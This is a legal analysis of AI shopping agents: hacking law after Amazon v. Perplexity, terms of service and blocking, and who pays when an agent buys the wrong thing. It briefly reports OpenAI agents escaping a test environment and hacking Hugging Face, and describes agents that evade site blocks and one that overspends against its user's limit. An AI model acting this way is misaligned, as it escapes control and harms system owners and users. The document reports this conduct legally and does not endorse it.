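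Work accounts are more complicated because the account holder is the company. Suppose the office worker's employer has banned agents and she uses one anyway to claim the refund. If the agent runs in her own browser, Van Buren gives her a strong defence to a hacking claim, since she is entitled to enter the account and has only broken a rule about how to do it. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be more exposed to such a claim, because Nosal II suggests that an employee cannot give an outsider access that her employer has expressly withdrawn.

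The CFAA also requires intent, and an agent may enter systems its user never thought of. This problem drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Techdirt reports a general consensus that the CFAA probably does not cover such an incident, in part because no human decided to break in. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that agents are testing the law's assumption of human intent and that Congress may need to act. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and experts over whether to use the CFAA, consumer-protection regulation or new legislation against the companies that make such agents.

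A user whose agent strayed into someone else's files could make the same argument about intent. It would be much weaker if the user had told the agent to get the data by any means, or had watched it break in and let it continue.

Between August and early December 2026, no other court appears to have ruled on whether an agent that uses a customer's login violates the CFAA. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit may follow its ruling but do not have to.

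### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorized. That computer can be the user's own, so a vendor would gain less from showing that its servers never contacted the shop. Consent must come from someone entitled to control that kind of access, and it isn't clear whether an account holder can give it to an agent or only the service can. After a warning letter, a vendor would find it hard to deny knowing that the service objected. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a narrower minimum. Member states must punish intentional access "without right" where the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Permission can come from the system's owner or another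 holder of rights in it, which might include the account holder. The preamble states that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. An agent that enters with the customer's valid login has a good argument that it has infringed no security measure, but the argument is weaker if the agent disguises itself to get past a block. National laws may also go further than the directive.

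## What can a website still do through its terms and by blocking?

A website operator can still ban agents in its terms, close the accounts of customers who use them, sue for breach of contract and block the agents' traffic. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity concerned hacking statutes and did not affect these options. But the terms most clearly bind customers, whom the operator is reluctant to sue, and the agent vendor it wants to stop may never have agreed to them.

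### How terms bind an account holder

Terms of service are a contract, so a service that relies on them must show that the customer agreed. US courts usually accept this when a customer clicks a button beside a clear statement that clicking means accepting the terms. They are more sceptical of a bare link at the foot of a page. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms behind such a link, even though the link was close to the checkout button. In *Douglas* (2007), a case about a telephone company, the same court held that a business cannot change a contract merely by posting a new version online, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes.

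A service that adds a clause on agents to old terms therefore needs to tell its existing customers. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced new rules on agents to the merchants who sell through its site and treated their continued use of the service as acceptance. One merchant replied that the link to the new Agent Policy led to the wrong page. Another asked whether a service that recovers money from Amazon for sellers would now count as an agent.

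Amazon's terms for shoppers, the *Conditions of Use* (2025), apply to anyone who uses the site. A customer agrees to them on behalf of her household and anyone else who uses her account, and accepts responsibility for everything that happens under her password. If the supplier in the refund example had the same terms, the office worker's company could not avoid responsibility for a breach by pointing out that the agent had filled in the form.

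Proving loss is harder. Contract law generally compensates for loss rather than punishing a breach, and a customer whose agent buys a kettle has paid the full price for it. The shop may have lost the chance to show her an advertisement, but that is worth very little for one sale. The social network X has tried to solve a similar problem by fixing damages in advance. Terms it introduced in November 2024 set them at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in breach of its rules. Courts enforce such clauses only within limits, and no ordinary user's agent would come near that volume.

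A website can close a user's account without going to court or proving a loss. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts and cancel orders at its sole discretion, and a customer's licence to use the site ends if she breaks the terms. For a business that depends on one supplier, this threat is probably more serious than a lawsuit. But closing an account also means losing a paying customer, which may be why Amazon has directed its efforts at vendors.

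### What current terms provide on agents

eBay's user agreement, in the version in force since 20 February 2026, forbids robots, scrapers and other automated means of access without eBay's express permission. The new version gives examples, among them "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI that drives these agents) and any end-to-end process that tries to place orders without human review. Human review appears only in that last example. An agent that finds a camera and leaves the final click to the user may still break the rule, because it remains an LLM-driven bot.

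Amazon's terms, as written, are more permissive. An agent may use the site if every request it sends contains the label "Agent/" followed by its name. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, get around a block, or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out software. It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and stay away if Amazon has asked it to. Amazon may also limit any agent at its sole discretion. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by an independent service that tracks changes to terms, shows these terms still in place on 11 August 2026, a week after the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

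An agent that obeys these rules gives Amazon the information needed to block it. The customer can do little to comply, because the vendor decides what label its software sends. Amazon defines an agent broadly, as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. Read literally, this definition could cover a simple script that reorders printer ink.

LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits using "bots or other unauthorized automated methods" to access the service, send messages or post, and its rules also cover browser plug-ins. Southwest Airlines bars automated tools from its website and prohibits other companies from selling its flights without approval. US banks tend to rely more on assigning responsibility than on prohibition, and their online agreements typically make a customer who shares her password responsible for what the recipient does with it. Consumer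 law limits how much of that responsibility a bank can place on the customer.

eBay and LinkedIn thus start from a ban with room for approved exceptions, and Amazon starts from conditional admission with a right to refuse. In practice the difference may be small. Under either approach, the account holder's wish to use an agent is not enough.

### Suing the agent vendor

An analysis of Amazon's original complaint, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued that the CFAA was never designed for violations rooted in contract. After the August ruling, lawyers for retailers gave similar advice in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). They said that contract and tort claims remained open and that retailers should ban unauthorized agents explicitly, obtain clear consent to the ban, and keep records of warnings, blocks and evasion. The requirements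 below are broadly those of California, where Amazon sued Perplexity, but Amazon's own terms apply Washington state law to disputes with customers.

To win a claim for **breach of contract**, the service must prove that it had a contract with the defendant, that the service kept its own side or had an excuse, that the defendant broke the contract, and that the service suffered a loss as a result. Against a vendor, the hardest element to prove is the contract itself. Amazon's terms cover others who use a customer's account, but a shopper cannot normally commit a company to a contract without that company's authority. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning makes it even harder to argue that the terms bind Perplexity, because if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Perplexity may not be using the account at all.

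A vendor can also bind itself to a website's terms by holding its own accounts there. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleged that an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders from November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity would find it difficult to deny having accepted the terms for those accounts, though it could dispute whether those terms govern what Comet's users do with their own accounts. A vendor may also accept terms by its conduct. In 2021 a federal court in Texas ordered the travel site Kiwi.com to stop selling Southwest's flights without permission. Kiwi had kept using Southwest's website after receiving letters that described the terms, and the court treated this as agreement. That reasoning would apply better to an agent running on the vendor's own servers than to one running in the user's browser.

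LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ shows that a website can use a contract claim to stop a scraper that agreed to its terms, even if reading public pages probably doesn't violate the CFAA, the hacking law. After hiQ's success under the CFAA, the case returned to the trial court, where the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, according to Ropes & Gray. The case ended in December 2022 with a consent judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction that required hiQ to stop scraping.

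The parties agreed on the $500,000, so it is a poor guide to what a court would award. hiQ's position was also weaker than that of most agent vendors, because it had accepted LinkedIn's agreement itself and collected information about other people to sell to their employers. Comet's users, by contrast, are real customers who ask for help with their own accounts.

**Inducing breach of contract.** A service can bring this claim against a vendor it has no contract with. It must prove that it had a valid contract with the customer, that the vendor knew of that contract and acted intentionally to cause a breach or disruption, that a breach or disruption occurred, and that loss resulted. Much of this fits Perplexity's Comet. A customer who lets an unlabelled agent into her account breaks Amazon's terms, and the agent is unlabelled because Perplexity built it that way.

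Amazon can also show that Perplexity knew. According to the marketing news site PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity in August 2025, and a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive on 12 and 29 September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop "using, enabling, or deploying" Comet's agents in the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). "Enabling" matters for this claim because it covers helping customers use the agents as well as using them directly.

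Perplexity has two promising replies. The first is that Amazon must show loss. The second is that in California, a company that interferes with a contract either side can end at will is liable only if it did something independently wrongful, such as breaking a statute or committing fraud. Amazon's contracts with shoppers fit this rule because either the shopper or Amazon can close the account at any time. If the hacking claims fail, Amazon may need to show that Comet's resemblance to Chrome was legally a deception.

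To win a claim for **trespass to chattels**, a service must prove that the defendant intentionally interfered with its computers without permission and caused harm. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court stopped a price-comparison company whose software sent eBay up to 100,000 requests a day. The California Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). It rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel staff, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked.

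An agent that files one refund claim puts about as much load on a server as a person does, and may load fewer pages. A service would need evidence that agents together slow its systems down, and would then have to separate one vendor's share of the slowdown from the rest. Staff time spent on detecting agents probably does not count as harm to the machines.

**Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can sue only if it has lost money or property, and it can obtain an injunction or the return of what the defendant took, but not damages. The "unlawful" branch requires a violation of another law, so it adds little if the hacking claims fail. Between competitors, "unfair" generally means conduct that threatens competition in the way antitrust law forbids, and a new shopping agent seems more likely to increase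 competition than to threaten it. The "fraudulent" branch fits the allegation that Comet passed itself off as Chrome. However, shoppers knew what they were using, and courts disagree about whether a business can sue over a deception aimed at itself.

Of the four, inducing breach seems to fit best when the agent runs in the user's browser. When it runs on the vendor's servers, ordinary breach of contract becomes more plausible, because the vendor's own machines use the site after the vendor has received the terms.

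### Amazon's amended complaint

Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September 2026, eleven days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling. Constantin reports that Amazon relies more on contract law than on hacking law in the filing, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

The accusation presumably concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon. According to PPC Land, Perplexity supported its account of the product in its appeal brief by quoting Amazon's expert, who had conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". Perplexity also said in the brief that the Assistant could not log in by itself and that the user had to further authorize purchases manually.

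If Amazon can now prove direct contact, that would weaken the factual basis of the August ruling and could revive its hacking claims. Amazon will have to explain why its expert found none earlier. Perplexity may have changed Comet after the expert examined it, in which case the expert's finding and Amazon's new allegation could both have been true when made. The contract theories do not depend on this dispute, because a customer can break Amazon's terms whichever computer sends the request. The court appears not to have ruled on the amended complaint as of early December 2026.

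### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, Meta's new agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening before filing the amended complaint. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was relying on its contract with the customer, although its real target was Meta.

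According to several news reports collected by Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta never announced that Muse would enter its store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also alleged that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

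At launch, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explained that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. Passwords, including those the user types into the browser herself, go into secure storage there, and Muse can use them "without seeing them". A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it makes a purchase.

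TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that Amazon's account partly contradicts Meta's reassurances. The two can be reconciled, because Meta's reassurances are about what the AI model can see, while Amazon's objection is about where the password is stored. By Meta's own description, that is a machine in Meta's cloud. Meta promised a version for later in 2026 in which only the user would hold the encryption key, so that "not even Meta" could read the contents. This suggests that Meta could technically read them in the launch version.

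Muse also carries the extra hacking-law risk of a browser that runs on the vendor's servers, because Meta's computers contact the shop. Meta added to that risk by refusing Amazon's request to stay out. Amazon first responded with technical measures, which took effect within days of Muse's launch.

### How blocking works and whom it catches

To block an agent, a service first has to recognise it. The simplest method is to look for the agent's declared name or for network addresses that belong to its vendor. If the agent declares nothing, the service can compare its "fingerprint", a combination of technical traits such as the browser's version, fonts and order of headers, with those of known software. It can also watch behaviour, such as how quickly a visitor moves between pages. It can then refuse the page, show a warning, demand a CAPTCHA or a code from the user's phone, slow the connection,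 or freeze the account.

Vendors can find ways around a block. Amazon put up a barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. A block is still useful when it fails, because Amazon's terms forbid evasion and a vendor that changes its software to get through gives Amazon evidence that the vendor knew Amazon objected.

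Each of these methods sometimes mistakes a person for a machine. People who navigate by keyboard or screen reader move through pages in unusual patterns. Privacy browsers hide some of the traits that fingerprinting relies on. An office may send all its traffic through one network address, so one employee's agent can trigger extra checks for everyone there. A filter that detects the Comet browser, rather than only its Assistant, also turns away customers who use Comet to shop by hand.

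A stricter filter blocks more agents but also mistakenly blocks more people. Agents in ordinary browsers make this trade-off worse. Google's auto browse runs inside the same Chrome that hundreds of millions of shoppers use, so a service that blocked Chrome's fingerprint would lose much of its business. It has to identify these agents by their behaviour, which is less certain. Remote browsers such as Muse's are easier to block because they connect from data centres, and few human customers do.

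### Who should decide

Amazon's argument for control starts with security. When it asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, it warned that "potentially destructive AI agents" could enter secure systems and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against the consequences (MLex, 2026). Shops do have to deal with stolen accounts and disputed orders, and they cannot inspect the agent vendor's model. A customer who installs an agent may also expose other people's information as well as her own, such as the addresses of friends she has sent presents to.

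Amazon also wants to protect its relationship with customers. If an agent orders the wrong size, the shop has to handle the return. But the relationship also brings in advertising money, which TechSpot puts at $68 billion for the previous year, about a tenth of Amazon's revenue. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF in supporting Perplexity on appeal. Browser makers have an evident interest in the outcome, because a shop that may choose which software its customers use could in principle reject a browser that blocks advertisements. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to customers' interests, warning in an opinion quoted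 by MediaPost that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon's comparison with food delivery is weaker than it looks, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's meals to the app's own customers, whereas Comet's user already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand. Using Comet is more like sending an assistant to a shop. The shop may refuse an assistant who behaves badly, but refusing one because of who employs them needs a better justification.

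The requirement that agents identify themselves is the most defensible part of Amazon's terms. It lets a service investigate fraud and stop a faulty agent without disrupting everyone else. But Amazon also reserves the right to block any agent that identifies itself, which gives vendors a reason to hide theirs. US antitrust law gives these vendors little help because it rarely requires a company to deal with a rival. European authorities have gone further. After Meta barred rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business tools, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban during the authority's investigation.

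### When the law makes a service open the door

Banks had the same argument about 15 years earlier. Budgeting apps and payment companies asked customers for their online-banking passwords, logged in as them and read the pages, a practice called screen scraping. The bank saw a normal login, often from an unfamiliar data centre. The app could do whatever the customer could, and the customer could usually end its access only by changing the password.

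German banks' terms barred customers from entering their PINs and one-time codes on other companies' sites, which shut out payment services such as Sofort that relied on those credentials. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that these terms broke competition law because they went beyond what security required and kept cheaper rivals out of online payments.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) limits a bank's power to block outside companies from customer accounts. Since 2018, a bank has had to let a licensed or registered company read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer explicitly consents. The bank may not require a contract with that company. It may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. The company must identify itself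 to the bank, and a regulator supervises it.

Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 moved most of this traffic away from shared passwords. A customer now usually connects a budgeting app much as she would connect an agent through OAuth. She logs in with the bank itself, approves access to particular accounts, and can later cancel the app's token without changing her password. For a payment, she generally has to approve the amount and the recipient, and her approval covers only those details. If a supplier handled refunds this way, an agent with approval for $40 could not claim $400.

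PSD2 settles for banks the question that Amazon and Perplexity are still disputing. Under it, a company that identifies itself does not give the bank a veto over its access. But implementing PSD2 took years of technical disputes, and it applies only to payment accounts. To use it, an AI company would need a licence or a licensed partner.

The United States has a similar law but no enforceable rule to implement it. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their financial data in electronic form. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share the data, free of charge, with companies the customer authorizes, through an interface that does not need the customer's password. The largest banks had to comply by April 2026, but banks sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. In 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, decided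 to rewrite the rule, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it until the rewrite was finished. Many US banks already offer tokens under private agreements with data companies, which give the banks more room to set conditions and charge fees than the rule would.

The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest to requiring shops to give agents access. It imposes duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, and has covered Amazon's marketplace since 2023. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and third parties they authorize, free and continuous access to the data they have provided or generated on the platform. An agent vendor could use this to obtain a customer's order history without scraping it. The article covers only data, so it does not oblige Amazon to let the agent place an order or claim a refund. In January 2026 the European Commission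 also opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. Those proceedings fall under a separate duty that applies to operating systems, not websites.

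## Who is bound when an agent buys, pays or agrees to something?

An agent's purchase normally binds its user, even if nobody read the order first, because US law treats the agent as the user's tool. Who bears the cost of a mistake depends on the shop's returns policy, the method of payment and the agent vendor's terms. The law is least clear on payments, because the main US rules date from the 1970s and were written for cases where one person lends a card or code to another.

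### Why software can make a contract for its user

Only people and organisations can be parties to a contract. In the 1990s, lawyers worried that a sale between two computers might be invalid because no human had intended it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for US states to adopt, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999, which established that such a sale can be valid. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

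Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without an individual's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The commissioners explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. One of the commissioners' examples is a computer that orders goods when it receives certain inventory data.

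That computer follows fixed rules, whereas an AI agent may choose a product its user has never heard of. The commissioners had already written that artificial intelligence might let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. In its ruling on computer access, the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool, a word the commissioners had applied to electronic agents 27 years earlier.

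The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither Act replaces the ordinary law on fraud, mistake or unfair terms.

The answer is less clear when the law requires a business to inform a consumer or obtain her consent. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US banking trade group, describes a 2025 symposium on this question in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). Participants asked whether a business meets that duty if only the agent receives the disclosure. Some thought agents might read dense disclosures better than people do. But a consumer who never sees a fee loses the chance to object to it, even if her agent understood it.

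Outside the United States, the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national laws. UNCITRAL (2025) explains that Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whomever the parties' agreed procedure identifies, or otherwise to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. An unexpected result alone does not change this. Factors in identifying the person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A vendor controls much of a shopping agent's behaviour, but the user requests and receives the purchase, so the action would probably be attributed to the user.

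### How a human agent differs

Suppose a company sends an employee to buy a chair for at most $60, and he buys one for $600. He lacked actual authority, which is the authority an agent reasonably believes he has from what his principal (here, the company) has said and done. The company may still be bound by apparent authority if its own conduct led the shop to believe he could spend that much, for example by making him purchasing manager. Otherwise the company can refuse the purchase, unless it ratifies the deal by knowingly keeping the chair. If the company refuses, the shop can claim against the employee, who implicitly promised that he had authority.

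The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, excludes computer programs from these rules and describes them as instruments of the people who use them. Software cannot agree to serve anyone, owes no duty of loyalty and has no money to compensate a seller. Apparent authority also fits poorly, because it depends on the seller knowing that it is dealing with a representative. A shop that receives an order from the user's browser, with her cookie attached, generally believes it is dealing with the user herself.

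The tool rule can bind a user to a contract when agency law would not. Under agency law, an employer may not be bound if an employee exceeds his authority. The user of a tool doesn't have that defence, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

The agent vendor, however, is a company and could be the user's agent in the legal sense, in which case it might owe her loyalty. The Consumer Bankers Association compares this to an estate agent who works for a buyer but is paid by someone else, and who must normally disclose the payment and get the buyer's consent. An AI vendor that earned commission from shops would have a similar conflict. Vendors can try to disclaim this role in their terms, but it is unclear how far courts would let them.

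### A $60 lamp that costs $600

A user tells her agent to buy a desk lamp for $60. The agent instead uses her saved card to buy a designer lamp, correctly listed at $600, from a shop that never sees her instruction.

The contract probably binds her. The order came from her account through a tool she had chosen to use, and under UETA it doesn't matter that she hadn't seen the price.

UETA's error rules offer the user little help. Section 10(2) lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from her error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have had no benefit from them. This protects a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a site with no confirmation page. In the lamp case, the user's own agent made the error, and the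 commissioners' comments leave such errors to the general law of mistake. Section 10(2) would not apply even if she had typed $600 by accident, because she would have made that error in dealing with her own agent, not the shop's.

Section 10(1) covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If a shop had promised to text a customer before accepting any order above $100 and forgot, the customer could cancel the order. Few shops make this promise to consumers.

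Under the general law of mistake, a party who alone was mistaken can usually escape the contract only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. She must also not have taken the risk of the mistake herself. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake when someone buys a $600 lamp for $600, and the price is not unconscionable. The buyer also arguably took the risk by letting the agent buy without checking. Her case would be stronger if the agent had ordered 600 lamps for a one-bedroom flat, because the shop might then have had reason to suspect a mistake.

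In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered how the law of mistake applies to contracts made between computer programs. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's software sold at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court held that the reversal breached Quoine's contract. Because the programs were deterministic and had no knowledge of their own, the majority examined what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the firm's software. This approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody at the vendor decided in advance how it would choose what to buy.

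Article 8 of the UN Model Law, which countries may leave out, would prevent the shop from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that she did not expect it. The lamp buyer might meet the first condition, although a warning that the agent makes mistakes would weaken her case. She would not meet the second, because the shop had no reason to know that she did not expect the agent's action.

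In practice, her best remedy is probably to return the lamp. US law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds, so whether she can depends on the shop's policy. EU and UK consumers normally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase without giving a reason, so a similar error might cost them only the return postage. That right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, where an agent's mistake can be expensive.

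She could also claim the difference from the agent vendor. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, identifies disputes between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf as the main legal risk. A fixed limit of $60 gives her a strong argument, but many instructions are less precise. Goodwin gives the example of an agent booking a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that they obviously wanted a ticket they could use. Goodwin expects courts to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The cost of a claim may matter more than its merits when the loss is $540. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, partly because vendors' terms often require arbitration and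 bar group actions.

Businesses cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agents they use. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds on bereavement fares. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, takes a similar position.

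### When the agent has the bank login

A bank may have to refund an unauthorized payment even when the purchase behind it was valid. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the usual limits, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, a consumer loses at most $50 if she reports an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days. After 60 days, her liability has no cap. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized. It must also have given her certain information beforehand, including how to report a problem, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

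The definition of "unauthorized" causes the difficulty. In CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an unauthorized transfer is one that:

- a person other than the consumer initiated,
- without actual authority,
- and from which the consumer received no benefit.

The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device (a card, code or other means of access), until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given.

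The regulation limits the word "person" to humans and organisations, so an AI agent is not one. A court could therefore treat the agent as a tool the consumer used to initiate the transfer herself, so the transfer would not count as unauthorized. Or it could treat the vendor as the person she gave her login to and apply the rule for relatives and co-workers, but she would have to pay for the lamp under either reading.

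The choice matters if she later tells her bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers. If the vendor is the person who had her login, her notice should protect her from then on. If she made every transfer herself with a tool, there is no other person whose authority she can withdraw. In either case, disconnecting the agent in the vendor's app doesn't notify the bank, so she should also contact the bank and change her password.

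A consumer has a better argument for a refund if she never gave the vendor her login. If the agent runs in her own browser, her password may stay on her device, so she could say she had not furnished it to anyone. If the vendor's system then started a transfer she had not asked for, the bank might have to refund her. She would also have a stronger claim if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because Regulation E protects consumers when someone obtains their access device by fraud.

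Goodwin considers it largely settled that users who hand over their credentials, whether to a human or an AI, bear the resulting losses rather than their bank. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. Goodwin is probably right about ordinary mistakes by an agent with a bank login, but it does not address who legally counts as the recipient of the credentials.

Credit cards offer more protection. Regulation Z generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Under that broad test, an agent's overspending may well count as authorized. Goodwin notes that a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the lamp buyer refused the delivery, she might recover her money that way, and the shop would normally bear the loss.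 In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, expects unhappy users to rely on returns and chargebacks (card payments reversed through the bank). Shops have reason to worry about customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent.

Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold a business customer to a payment order even if nobody at the business authorized it.

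### What banks and regulators have said

Banks have begun to act before the courts have ruled. *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that major US banks were detecting and removing outside agents. Wells Fargo changed its online terms in November to hold customers responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights, so such a clause can't make them pay for a transfer that Regulation E treats as unauthorized. The clause mainly strengthens the bank's position where the regulation is unclear or does not apply.

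A bank also has trouble judging these disputes because it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Speakers at a November banking conference discussed how a bank might verify what a shopper had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

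The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau appears to have issued no rule on this question by early December 2026. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that the bureau asked for comments in August 2025 on who may act as a consumer's "representative" in obtaining financial data. The think tank wants the bureau to update Regulation E, arguing that the current text would deny consumers their usual dispute rights when an agent orders the wrong item. New York's financial regulator has said it wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026).

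### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European law normally requires strong customer authentication before a payment, which means the bank must verify two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. Her approval covers only a particular amount and recipient, so a European lamp buyer would typically see €600 and the shop's name in her banking app before any money left her account.

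This check would catch many mistakes, but the user would have to be available for each purchase. Banks may skip it for some payments, including many under €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and payments to recipients on the customer's trusted list. When an agent buys different things from different shops, its payments often fit none of these exceptions. In Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, the law firm Pinsent Masons argues that the requirements were designed for payments started by humans and suit autonomous agents poorly.

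If the user approves the €600 payment without reading the request, she has still authorized it. If she gives the agent access to her phone's codes, the agent might pass the check without her. The bank's record of a successful login would not necessarily prove that she had consented, but the bank could argue that sharing the codes was gross negligence, which would remove the usual €50 limit on her liability.

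A European payer also has a refund right that might apply to some payments made through agents. If she lets a shop take payments without fixing the exact amount, and it takes more than she could reasonably have expected, she can generally claim the money back within eight weeks. This right wouldn't cover the €600 if she had approved that amount in her banking app.

Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU and is now reconsidering them. Payment Expert (2026) reported that in March 2026 the country's financial regulator listed payments by agents as a policy question in a formal priorities document for the first time. The current rules require a customer's explicit consent to a payment, and it isn't clear how a general instruction to an agent meets that requirement. In a July consultation, the government asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change.

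### Signed mandates and payment protocols

Payment and technology companies have responded with protocols that record more about what a user approved. These generally rely on digital signatures, which let others check who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

In the version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) published in September 2025, Google calls the signed records mandates. When the user is present, the shop signs a "cart mandate" listing the items and price, and the user approves it with a key on her device. For a purchase made while she is away, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance, setting limits such as a product description, a maximum price and an expiry date. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

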